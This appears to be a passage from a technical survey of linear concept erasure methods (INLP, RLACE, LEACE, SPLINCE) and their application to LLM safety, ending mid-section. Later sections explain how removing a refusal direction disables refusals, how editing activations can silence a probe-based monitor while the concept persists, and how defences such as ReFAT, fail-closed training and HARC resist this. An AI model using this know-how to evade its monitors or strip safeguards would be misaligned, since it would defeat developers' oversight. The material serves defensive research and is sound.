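INLP works against one classifier at a time. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) instead looked for a projection that would work against all linear predictors at once. They described the problem as a game in which one player chooses a linear predictor to minimize the loss and the other chooses which directions to project out to maximize it. A good projection keeps the loss high even for the best linear predictor trained in response to it.

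For linear regression, they solved the game exactly. The direction to remove is the covariance between the representation and the concept, a vector that records how much each coordinate varies together with the label. INLP starts with the weights of the best regressor, which generally point elsewhere. With two classes, labelled z = 1 and z = 0,

Cov(h, z) = p(1 − p) δ

where h is the activation and p is the share of examples with z = 1. The covariance therefore points along the mean difference.

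The game has no such exact solution for classification, so their method, RLACE, searches for a solution by gradient descent. They tested it on short biographies represented by BERT, an early language model from Google, aiming to remove the subject's gender while keeping the information needed to predict their profession.

| Method | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
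| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time, so erasing one well-chosen direction was enough. INLP needed a hundred directions more because of how INLP works than because of how BERT represents gender.

The same year, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reached a similar result without any search. Its method, mean projection, projects out the difference between the class means once. This guarded word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the similarities between words less. In the two-coordinate example, mean projection turns an activation (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂). The second coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so no probe can do better than chance.

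### The theorem behind LEACE

*LEACE* explains why removing the mean difference works. It proves that a representation is linearly guarded exactly when its covariance with the concept is zero. With two classes, the covariance is a multiple of the difference between the class averages, so it is zero exactly when the averages are equal.

One half of the proof reuses a step from the worst-case argument for the mean difference: replacing a linear predictor's scores with their class averages cannot raise a convex loss. If the classes have the same average activation, their average scores are also equal, so the predictor can do no better than a constant guess. The other half covers classes whose average activations differ. Adding a very small weight along the mean difference to the best constant guess slightly raises the scores of the class that should score higher. This lowers the logistic loss,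 so a linear predictor can do better than any constant guess.

The theorem gives a simple test for any eraser of the form r(h) = Ph + b, where P is a matrix and b a fixed vector. Such an eraser guards the concept if and only if

P · Cov(h, z) = 0

INLP's first round fails this test because its matrix sends the probe's weights to zero, and the covariance points in a different direction. Mean projection passes, as do many other matrices, because the condition requires only that a matrix send the covariance to zero.

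LEACE uses this freedom to change the activations as little as possible. Its formula is

r(h) = h − T⁺ Q T (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. T is the whitening matrix (Σ^½)⁺, where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the data and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which is the inverse or the nearest thing to one if no inverse exists. Multiplying by T rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. Q then picks out the part of the rescaled data that correlates with the concept, and T⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from the original activation.

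### One eraser, two directions

With two classes, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − [w·(h − μ) / w·δ] δ

where w = Σ⁻¹δ. The covariance matrix of all the data differs from the one within each class only by a multiple of the mean difference times itself, so w points in the same direction as the best probe's weights. LEACE therefore reads the concept along the probe direction and subtracts it along the mean difference. It uses the first to decide how much to remove and the second to decide where to remove it from.

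In the two-coordinate example, μ is zero and w·δ is 1. LEACE subtracts x₁ − 0.8x₂ from the first coordinate, so

(x₁, x₂) becomes (0.8x₂, x₂)

The probe gave the noisy negative example from earlier, at (0.7, 1.2), a score of −0.26. Mean projection moves this example to (0, 1.2), discarding its first coordinate. LEACE adds 0.26 to the first coordinate, which moves the example to (0.96, 1.2). The new value, 0.96, is the best linear prediction of the first coordinate from the second, which contains no information about the concept.

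The table compares the three erasers. The change is the average squared distance between the original activation and the edited one.

| Eraser | Reads along | Subtracts along | Best probe afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of INLP | (1, −0.8) | (1, −0.8) | 59% | 0.37 |
| Mean projection | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 50% | 1.25 |
| LEACE | (1, −0.8) | (1, 0) | 50% | 0.61 |

One round of INLP changes the activations least but doesn't erase the concept. Erasing it takes a second round, which raises the change to 2.25.

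LEACE reads along the probe direction because that keeps the edit small. An eraser that subtracts along δ could read along any vector v scaled so that v·δ = 1 and still pass the theorem's test, because it would send δ to zero. The size of the edit depends on how much the reading v·h varies across the data, and most of that variation is noise. Reading along the mean difference gives a variance of 1.25. Reading along the best probe gives the lowest possible variance, 0.61, because its weights cancel as much noise as a linear reading can, which is also what makes the probe accurate.

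With the true label of every activation, the eraser could do better still. It would subtract 0.5 from the first coordinate of each positive example and add 0.5 for each negative one, for a change of only 0.25. *LEACE* includes a version for this case. The labels aren't available when a system is in use, so the ordinary version uses the probe's reading as a noisy substitute.

Removing the probe direction disables one detector, but a new one can replace it. Removing the mean difference disables every linear detector trained in the usual way, and the mean difference is also usually the better direction for steering. Both facts depend on where the class averages lie, and neither guarantees that the model acts on the concept. In this example, LEACE leaves the second coordinate unchanged, so if the later layers used only that coordinate, erasing the concept would not affect them.

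### How small is the smallest change?

Among erasers that multiply activations by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change. This is true for every inner product used to measure the change, so nobody has to decide in advance which coordinates matter most.

LEACE can make a vector longer, which an orthogonal projection such as mean projection never does. In the two-coordinate example, LEACE turns (0, 1) into (0.8, 1). Applying it to every layer of some models made activations at certain layers grow until the computation failed. The solution was to blend in some of the orthogonal projection wherever the erased activations would otherwise vary more than the originals.

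Researchers often erase a concept to find out whether a model uses it, but an imprecise eraser also damages other information, so the choice of eraser affects what the experiment seems to show. *LEACE* compares methods for erasing parts of speech from BERT, using 18 categories such as noun and verb. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still hadn't erased the concept, while LEACE removed 17. Editing layer 6 harmed the model's predictions most with INLP, whereas with LEACE the most harmful layer to edit was 11, and edits before layer 8 had little effect.

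The same problem appears in larger models. Erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Orthogonal projection, the version of mean projection for more than two classes, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency (2.90). Removing random directions had no measurable effect. The model clearly uses part-of-speech information to make predictions, but orthogonal projection alone would overestimate how much it depends on it.

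Part of speech is a broad concept that affects nearly every word, so these results don't show how LEACE would perform on something as narrow as the harmfulness of a request. The guarantee also holds only for the data used to compute the averages and covariances. On new requests, the class averages will still differ at least slightly after the edit, and may differ a lot if the requests are unlike those in the original data.

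### Keeping a signal while erasing another

A small change to the activations can still remove something useful. If most of the professors in a dataset are men, removing gender also removes some of the information that identifies professors. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second requirement to deal with this. Their method, SPLINCE, looks for the smallest change that satisfies

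P · Cov(h, z) = 0 and P · Cov(h, y) = Cov(h, y)

where z is the concept to erase and y is a label for the task to preserve.

Suppose the covariance between the activation and the task in the two-coordinate example points along (1, 1). Mean projection changes this vector to (0, 1), and LEACE changes it to (0.8, 1). SPLINCE maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), which leaves (1, 1) unchanged. The average squared change to the activations is only slightly larger, at 0.65 for SPLINCE compared with 0.61 for LEACE.

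SPLINCE has to change the activations much more when the concept and the task are closely aligned. If the task's signal points along (1, 0.1), SPLINCE has to map (x₁, x₂) to (10x₂, x₂), and the change is about 85. If it points along (1, 0), no solution exists, because SPLINCE would have to both remove and preserve the same direction. Harmfulness and refusal come close to this case in a well-behaved chat model, where the two labels nearly coincide.

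The extra requirement makes no difference if someone retrains a linear classifier on the erased activations without penalising large weights. Holstege and colleagues prove that, in that case, all erasers that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions. In the example, the classifier can use only x₂, no matter how the eraser fills in the first coordinate. The choice of eraser matters when the rest of the model stays fixed, as it usually does when researchers edit a language model's activations.

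Holstege and colleagues tested this on sentences about people's jobs by measuring how strongly Llama models preferred "he" to "she". They wanted to remove the influence of stereotypes, such as that plumbers are men, but keep that of facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. The table shows the factor by which a one-point rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he", so 1 means no influence.

| Model and eraser | Stereotype | Fact |
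|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unedited | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| With LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| With SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| With LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| With SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods largely removed the influence of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept more of the influence of facts. SPLINCE preserves the task's covariance exactly, which keeps the signal readable, but the model's use of that signal can still change. The influence of facts rose by about half in one model and fell by nearly a third in the other. These edits were at the last layer, and Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, where its changes can be too disruptive.

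### Erasing harm and stopping refusal

Projecting out a refusal direction uses the same formula as mean projection, and Arditi and colleagues derived their direction from a difference in means. But they chose it for its effect on behaviour, and their intervention succeeds if the model stops refusing. Erasure is judged by whether probes can still detect the concept, and an intervention can pass either test without passing the other.

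In an earlier example, a model refused whenever the sum of two coordinates exceeded 4. Harmful requests were at (3, 3) and harmless ones at (1, 1). Projecting out the first coordinate moves the harmful requests to (0, 3) and the harmless ones to (0, 1). Both sums are now below 4, so the model answers every request. The concept is still readable, though, because a probe on the second coordinate separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly.

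Something similar happened in Olmo 3 7B, where removing the refusal direction stopped all refusals but probes could still read moral content perfectly. One reason is that a mean difference is computed at a particular place in the network from a particular set of examples. Projecting it out guards the distinction there, but at other places or for other examples, the class averages may differ along directions that the projection doesn't remove.

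Erasing the concept doesn't necessarily stop the refusals. LEACE preserves the overall average, so in this example it would move every request to the average of the data. If half the requests are harmful, that average is (2, 2), and the model answers everything. If three-quarters are harmful, it is (2.5, 2.5), and the model refuses everything. Erasure makes the model treat harmful and harmless requests alike, but whether it answers or refuses them depends on the rest of the model and on the data used to fit the eraser.

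He et al. prove that when a concept and a task are statistically associated, any edit that hides the concept from linear probes, both in the data as a whole and among examples with the same task label, also removes the task's linear signal. So if harmfulness is associated with refusal, erasing harmfulness this completely also erases the linear refusal signal. They studied medical images, but the theorem applies to any two associated labels.

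Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. An eraser that hides harm in the data as a whole but keeps refusal readable must then leave harm readable among the refused requests, the answered ones, or both. If harm were unreadable in both groups, the activations for harmful and harmless requests would have the same average within each group, m₁ for refused requests and m₀ for answered ones. The overall average would be 0.95m₁ + 0.05m₀ for harmful requests and 0.05m₁ + 0.95m₀ for harmless ones, a difference of 0.9(m₁ − m₀). Hiding harm overall requires this difference to be zero, so m₁ must equal m₀, which removes the refusal signal too.

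## What erasure leaves behind

People who say they have removed a concept from a model may mean that the information is gone, that a certain class of probe cannot read it, or that the model no longer acts on it. If the information is gone from a layer's activations, neither probes nor later layers can recover it from them. But a model can still act on a concept that one class of probe cannot read, and it can stop acting on a concept that probes still read easily.

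In the earlier two-coordinate example, mean projection removes the class information, because the remaining coordinate can't be used to predict the class. By contrast, removing the refusal direction from Olmo 3 7B stopped the model from acting on a concept that probes could still detect.

Some probes can read a concept that others cannot. Suppose class A consists of activations at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B of activations at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally common. Both classes average (0, 0), so by LEACE's theorem the data are already linearly guarded, and LEACE would leave them unchanged. Multiplying the two coordinates still identifies the class, because the product is 1 for A and −1 for B.

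### Readers that escape a linear guarantee

A small neural network can make the same distinction without multiplying. The quantity |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| is 2 for class A and −2 for class B, and four simple artificial neurons can compute it. The later layers of a language model contain thousands of such neurons, so a guarantee against linear probes does not cover what those layers can compute.

After erasure, nonlinear probes can recover much more information about a concept than linear probes can. He et al. applied LEACE to 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, using representations from four image models. On new faces, linear probes trained on the erased representations had average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.55, close to chance. Small neural networks trained on the same data reached 0.86 to 0.90.

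A linear classifier with more than two classes can also leak an erased concept. In the four-point example, a classifier could give each point its own label, so someone who sees only the label would know whether the activation belongs to A or B. This is possible because choosing the label with the highest score is not a linear operation, even though each score is a linear function of the activation. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* proves that a classifier with two labels cannot leak the concept this way, at least within a simplified family of classifiers whose confidence takes only two values. This is because a second classifier applied to the output of the first would amount to a single linear classifier, which the guarantee already covers.

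The paper tested this on BERT's representations of biographies, after RLACE had erased gender. Classifiers with four to eight labels leaked almost all the information about gender, but they had been trained to reveal it through their labels, so the result shows what is possible, not how much an ordinary classifier leaks. Two-way classifiers trained to tell professions apart leaked little information about gender.

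A language model's output layer is a linear classifier with one class for each token in its vocabulary. Its choice among tokens can recover a linearly erased concept. Some researchers had argued that the layer could not do this because it is linear, but that argument holds only for the scores of individual tokens.

### Readable within each group

A concept can also be unreadable in the data as a whole but readable within groups, as the argument about harm and refusal showed. A one-coordinate example makes this concrete. Suppose a model refuses three-quarters of harmful requests and a quarter of harmless ones, and an eraser leaves the activations at these values:

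| | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0 | 4 |
| Harmless | 2 | 6 |

The coordinate averages 3 for both harmful requests (¾ × 4) and harmless ones (¾ × 2 + ¼ × 6), so it is linearly guarded. But every refused harmful request is at 4 and every refused harmless one is at 6, so anyone who can see the coordinate and whether the model refused can tell harmful from harmless requests without error.

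He and colleagues call this conditional leakage, and they measured it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The permitted task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the concept to hide was whether the image showed a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

After LEACE, the erased data still contained information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides. When the attacker knew the diagnosis and the test compared only patients who shared it, the AUROC was 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. A purely linear attack reached 0.606. Two other checks did not detect this remaining information. A linear probe for the tube had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, and the best attack on new images reached 0.804, which is less than the 0.886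 that someone could get by guessing from the diagnosis alone.

Besides giving incomplete protection, LEACE made the diagnosis harder to detect. A linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731, because LEACE removed much of what the tube and the diagnosis had in common. He and colleagues also built a version of LEACE that removes only the tube-related differences within each diagnosis. It left about as much conditional leakage (0.767) but kept the diagnosis much easier to detect (0.865). The medical evidence comes from a single pair of labels, and few images showed a tube without a collapsed lung. In the face photographs, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly associated, the modified version had a much smaller advantage.

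Harmfulness and refusal are usually more strongly associated than the tube and the diagnosis, so a test of whether harmfulness has been erased should examine refused and answered requests separately. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports such a within-class test and a nonlinear one, and describes its results as improvements at a given level of linear leakage, not as complete removal.

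### The price of removing everything

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much other information can survive when the erased activation is statistically independent of the concept. With h as the original activation, r as the erased one and z as the concept, perfect erasure implies

I(r; h) ≤ H(h | z)

The left side is the information the erased activation keeps about the original. The right side is the uncertainty about the original that remains for someone who knows the concept.

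Suppose there are four equally likely activations, two in each class. Identifying one takes two bits. The class supplies one of those bits, so at most one can survive erasure. An eraser reaches this limit by pairing each activation in one class with one in the other and mapping both to the same output. The output reveals which pair the activation came from but not which class.

The pairing works because each activation in one class can be matched with an equally likely activation in the other. If one class had a very common activation and a very rare one, while the other had two equally common ones, no pairing would make the outputs equally likely in both classes. Perfect erasure would still be possible, but the eraser would have to randomise some outputs and would lose more information. The derivation also assumes that there are finitely many activations, that none occurs in both classes,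 and that their probabilities are known. For real embeddings, experimenters have to estimate those probabilities from limited samples.

Pairing activations correctly requires knowing each one's class. This fits a conjecture in *LEACE* that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, the concept could be encrypted in the activations, and nobody could find and remove it without the key. *LEACE* therefore suggests that preventing every nonlinear method from reading the concept without damaging the representation is probably infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

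*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still called the general problem largely open. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) have since introduced a method that erases gradually, in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. This lets them track how much usefulness representations lose with each gain in protection. Representations from more capable models, which separate concepts better, lost less.

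*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* offers a guarantee, but only if its network perfectly reconstructs the original activation from the erased version and the concept, and the erased version is exactly independent of the concept. Training doesn't ensure either condition. The proof also assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping, which is plainly false for harmfulness if one wants to keep refusal. The same network can also steer activations, because supplying a different value of the concept during reconstruction produces an activation with that value.

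Even when an erased activation is fully independent of the concept, someone who knows a related fact may still be able to recover the concept. In an example from He and colleagues, the concept and the task label are two independent coin flips, and the erased activation records only whether they match. The activation alone gives no information about the concept, but anyone who also knows the task label can work out the concept exactly.

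### Removing a concept to see whether the model uses it

Researchers also erase concepts to learn what a model depends on. If the model uses a property, removing it should make the model's predictions worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this test to BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, in *Amnesic Probing*. They used INLP to remove six grammatical and semantic properties from the final activations, one at a time. In the main experiment the words were visible, and the unedited model identified about 94% of them correctly. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had.

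| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct, random removal | Words correct, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
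| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Elazar and colleagues found essentially no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage from removing it. This evidence is limited because it covers only six properties and ignores how easy each is to guess. When the properties are ranked by how much the probe's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the most common label, the rank correlation with the damage is about 0.77. Erasing the grammatical relations also meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions did nearly as much damage.

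Phrase boundaries are a more convincing example. A probe identified them about 25 percentage points more accurately than guessing, but removing them did no harm. Even this depends on the task, because when BERT had to predict hidden words, removing the boundaries lowered its score by 0.8 and 1.5 points.

Damage after removal can be misleading too. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that INLP can harm a classifier that never used the concept. Suppose the first coordinate, t, carries a person's profession and the second, c, carries gender. A profession classifier reads only the first. If profession and gender are associated in the data, a gender probe may learn weights such as (1, 2) instead of (0, 1). Projecting out that direction changes the first coordinate to

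t′ = 0.8t − 0.4c

Two people with t = 1 but c = 3 and c = −3 now have first coordinates of −0.4 and 2. The classifier used to give them the same answer, but it now gives them opposite answers because of their gender.

Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe for gender can put weight on a feature associated with gender, even if gender has its own coordinates that are enough for perfect accuracy. This can happen because training favours a wide gap between the classes, and the associated feature can widen that gap for the examples that are hardest to classify.

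They then tested classifiers trained so that they could not have learned to use the concept. One judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Whenever the contradiction and negation labels were correlated, INLP eventually reduced this classifier to guessing. Someone using an amnesic test would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation. Stopping INLP early did not help. In a synthetic test, by the time accuracy began to fall, changing the concept shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. Another common approach, which penalises a classifier during training if a probe can read the concept, usually left the concept in place.

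LEACE avoids the repeated projections that cause much of this damage, but it still removes correlated features, as the chest X-rays showed.

LEACE's smaller edits also made it possible to erase a concept from every layer, a procedure called concept scrubbing. Editing one layer changes the activations that reach the next, so erasers fitted separately on the unedited model may fail when used together. Scrubbing instead fits the erasers in layer order, each on activations from the model with all earlier erasers applied.

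*LEACE* reports that scrubbing parts of speech harmed Pythia 12B, an open research model, more than it harmed LLaMA. Pythia's prediction error rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte, which is worse than the 2.66 obtained by predicting each token from its frequency alone. A model that lacked only part-of-speech information could still use token frequencies, so some of the increase probably comes from feeding later layers activations unlike any they received in training. The size of the increase therefore doesn't measure how much the model depends on parts of speech.

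### How later layers restore what is missing

Scrubbing has to cover every layer because a concept erased at one layer can come back at the next. In the four-point example, a layer that computes |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| and adds the result to an unused third coordinate makes the class linearly readable again. Attention can also restore the concept by copying information from tokens that the edit did not touch.

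In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), a linear probe on an early layer explained 90% of the variation in a measure of galaxies' spatial extent, and after LEACE it explained none. Immediately after the next attention step, a new probe explained 90.9%, compared with 91.2% in the unedited model.

How much erased information BERT's later layers recovered depended on the layer it was removed from and on whether the words were visible or hidden. With visible words, when Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Removing it from a later layer lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. With hidden words, removal from the early layers lowered accuracy more than removal from the later ones. After removal from the second layer,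 probes on the layers above it reached at most about 42% accuracy.

*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) describes similar rebuilding in merged models, which combine the weights of several fine-tuned ones. The rebuilt component comes from interactions between the merged changes and is not a human concept. When it was removed early in the network, it returned at 99–100% of its original size and in almost the same direction. When it was removed later, with fewer layers left to rebuild it, it recovered to 94% or 84%. The paper's explanation is that the network keeps recomputing this component from other parts of the activations rather than storing it.

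Later layers can also restore a behaviour without restoring the erased information. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer can make another compensate, and that late MLP layers normally reduce the score of the most likely next token. Suppose an early component adds 5 to a token's score and a late layer then subtracts 40% of that, leaving 3. Disabling the early component removes both the 5 and the subtraction of 2, so the score falls by only 3. This would look like repair to an experimenter who expected a fall of 5, even though no other component replaced the disabled one.

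Models also have real backups. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites a well-studied mechanism that chooses the right name to complete a sentence. When researchers disabled the attention heads that normally supply the name, backup heads became active and heads that suppress names weakened. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models compensate for the loss of individual heads across ordinary training text, but the compensation was partial and noisy. All these studies disabled whole components, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens after removing a single direction. But they give a reason for the warning from Barez and colleagues that unchanged behaviour does not prove a model never used the removed information.

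### Silencing a probe

An activation monitor usually relies on a fixed probe at a fixed place in the network. An edit can make this probe's score the same for every request without fully removing the concept. The concept may remain along other directions at the same layer, in a form that only nonlinear probes can detect, or in later layers that have recomputed it. A second probe with a different layer, training data or type may therefore still detect harmful requests.

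The model's behaviour may not change either. Suppose a monitor reads the first coordinate and the model refuses whenever the second exceeds 2. Setting the first coordinate to zero disables the monitor, but the model still refuses the same requests. Conversely, an edit to the second coordinate could stop the refusals and leave the monitor working. Zhao and colleagues saw roughly this when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and the harmfulness signal hardly changed.

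A second probe is more useful against accidental changes, such as those from ordinary fine-tuning, than against deliberate ones, because optimisation against a known monitor can defeat it. Two probes trained on the same examples may also depend on the same features and fail together, so a backup is most useful when it uses different features from the original.

Failed probes cannot prove that a model no longer represents something dangerous, however many a developer tries, because a different probe might still detect it. One accurate probe, tested properly on new inputs, is enough to prove that the information is still there.

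## Whether defenders can remove or protect the control direction

Erasing the concept of harmfulness from a model's activations can destroy its ability to refuse, so a developer can't protect refusal just by deleting the direction an attacker would use. Developers have tried to hide the direction or to train models that refuse without it. Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that refusal matters less.

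### Keeping a direction secret

Keeping a mean-difference direction secret takes almost no effort but does little to protect it, because anyone who has the weights and two lists of labelled requests can recompute it. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that directions computed from separate sets of 300 prompts in Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, were nearly identical, with an average cosine of 0.99. Joad and colleagues found that some estimates were less effective than others in Gemma 2 9B, but someone with the weights can compare several and choose the most effective.

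An attacker may not need a direction to disable refusal. Arditi and colleagues also disabled it in Llama 3 8B by ordinary fine-tuning, which took about ten minutes on one processor, although they note that preparing good training examples took real effort. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) reports that thousands of open models with refusal removed are already available online. Publishing one more direction therefore adds very little to what attackers can already do.

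A trained monitor on a hosted model is easier to keep secret. Its weights depend on the developer's private examples, and its threshold depends on how many false alarms the developer will tolerate. Outsiders can't recompute either, because they never see the activations. Brugere and colleagues point out that a hosted service can also limit how often people use it and cut off their access. None of these protections applies to a downloaded copy of the model's weights.

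### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

If refusal depends too heavily on one direction, a developer can suppress that direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) introduced this method, known as ReFAT, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They had found that successful jailbreaks moved activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction, and that restoring the activations' normal value along that direction made most of the jailbreaks fail. Suppressing the direction could therefore stand in for new jailbreaks during training, and it took less computation than searching for them.

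ReFAT trains the model to refuse harmful requests, with the direction suppressed some of the time. It also trains the model to answer harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous. The direction changes as the weights change, so the procedure recomputes it every few steps. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers when the researchers suppressed the direction after training.

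| Model | No extra training | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Ordinary refusal training used the same examples but never suppressed the direction, so most of ReFAT's advantage over it comes from the suppression. ReFAT barely changed Llama 3's score on a broad knowledge test (65.9% before and 65.2% after). It also made most prompt-based attacks less successful, but it was weaker against requests whose language or style differed greatly from the plain instructions used to compute the direction.

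Later tests were much less favourable. Brugere and colleagues retrained ReFAT on eight models. When they removed the mean-difference direction, average harmful compliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64 with ReFAT and 0.46 with no defence. When the comparison also counted answer quality, ReFAT did better than no defence on Mistral 7B and a small Llama, which are close relatives of models in the original study. Brugere and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method and used its published default settings, which may not suit other models. Even so, ReFAT's original results don't carry over to every model.

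Two successors change how the training suppresses refusal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) computes one direction in advance and removes it at random during fine-tuning. It reports that directions updated during training were unstable and often failed the tests of adding and removing them. A fixed direction avoids this problem, but the trained model may come to rely on a different direction.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, instead try to build several independent routes to refusal. They compare current models to a safety device that fails open, so that a partial failure leaves the system unprotected. The earlier model that added up two coordinates fails open, because removing either one stops it from refusing a harmful request at (3, 3). If the model refused whenever *either* coordinate exceeded 2, it would still answer a harmless request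 at (1, 1), but it would also refuse the harmful request after its first coordinate was removed, leaving (0, 3).

Their training procedure is meant to produce this second kind of rule. It finds a direction whose removal disables refusal, suppresses that direction, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then looks for the next such direction and suppresses both, and so on. Across five models, this reduced the success rate of six prompt-based attacks by 90–97%, to an average of 1.6%, while the models still answered 88.5% of harmless prompts. Someone with the weights is harder to defend against than any of these attacks. In the example, removing both coordinates still stops the refusal, so extra routes make such a person's work harder but don't rule out success.

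### Spreading refusal over a longer reply

Labunets suggested that refusal becomes concentrated in a few dimensions because so many training examples start with the same words. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) had already tried a related solution in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*. They fine-tuned three small models on 4,289 harmful requests, each paired with a longer reply that gave a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason for it. The training data also included 5,711 ordinary examples, which helped preserve the models' usefulness.

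The table shows how many harmful requests the models refused after the researchers removed a refusal direction. They chose the most effective direction they could find whose removal left the answers reasonably coherent.

| Model | Standard refusals | Extended refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

Before any attack, the extra training lowered scores on a knowledge test by about one percentage point or less. The longer refusals are also more tedious for users. Removing the direction did more damage to these models than to the standard ones. Afterwards, 11% of Llama's answers were incoherent, and the smallest Qwen was much worse at predicting ordinary text. Abu Shairah and colleagues interpret this as a sign that refusal had become more entangled with the models' other abilities.

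The refusal rates may be too high because the judge model classified replies only as safe or unsafe. A reply that gave the neutral overview and then stopped would count as a refusal, although it was only evasive. An independent safety classifier gave similar results (89–95%) but has the same limitation. The study also tested only removal of a direction, so it does not show whether the longer refusals would persist after fine-tuning.

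### Tying harmfulness to refusal

A fine-tuning method called *HARC*, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, targets jailbreaks that suppress refusal but leave the harmfulness signal high. Let p_harm and p_ref be the cosines between the model's activations and its harmfulness and refusal directions. For a harmful request, the training penalty is

max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

If p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the first term is zero and the second is 0.4, so training pushes the refusal reading up. For a harmless request, the penalty is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes both readings down to zero. The formula trains the two readings to rise and fall on the same requests, though it doesn't directly reward agreement between them. After training, the two directions were also more closely aligned in the layers where the penalty applied.

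HARC applies the same penalties while the model writes its answer. The researchers had found that models often detect harmful content as they produce it, even if they did not detect the harm in the request. Another term keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

The evaluation used four kinds of jailbreak and measured attack success with severity ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, not as the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Average attack success fell from 0.430 to 0.092 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 on Qwen2.5 7B. Both models also refused fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous. On Llama 3.1 70B, average attack success fell from 0.618 to 0.064.

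The defence was still weakest against requests disguised as programming tasks, where attack success fell only from 0.35 to 0.29 on the smaller Llama. Activations for these requests were nearly perpendicular to both directions, so the coupling had little signal to strengthen. No defence that connects recognition to refusal can help when the model doesn't recognise the harm.

Coupling could also interfere with monitoring. Latent Guard, Zhao and colleagues' detector, relies on such jailbreaks leaving the harmfulness signal intact. An attack that still succeeds after HARC might suppress both signals and so disable the detector.

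These reductions apply only to attackers who write prompts. HARC's stated threat model excludes anyone who changes the weights, so a developer can't use the 4.67-fold reduction to judge how safe it is to release the model for download.

### Spoiling the estimate of the direction

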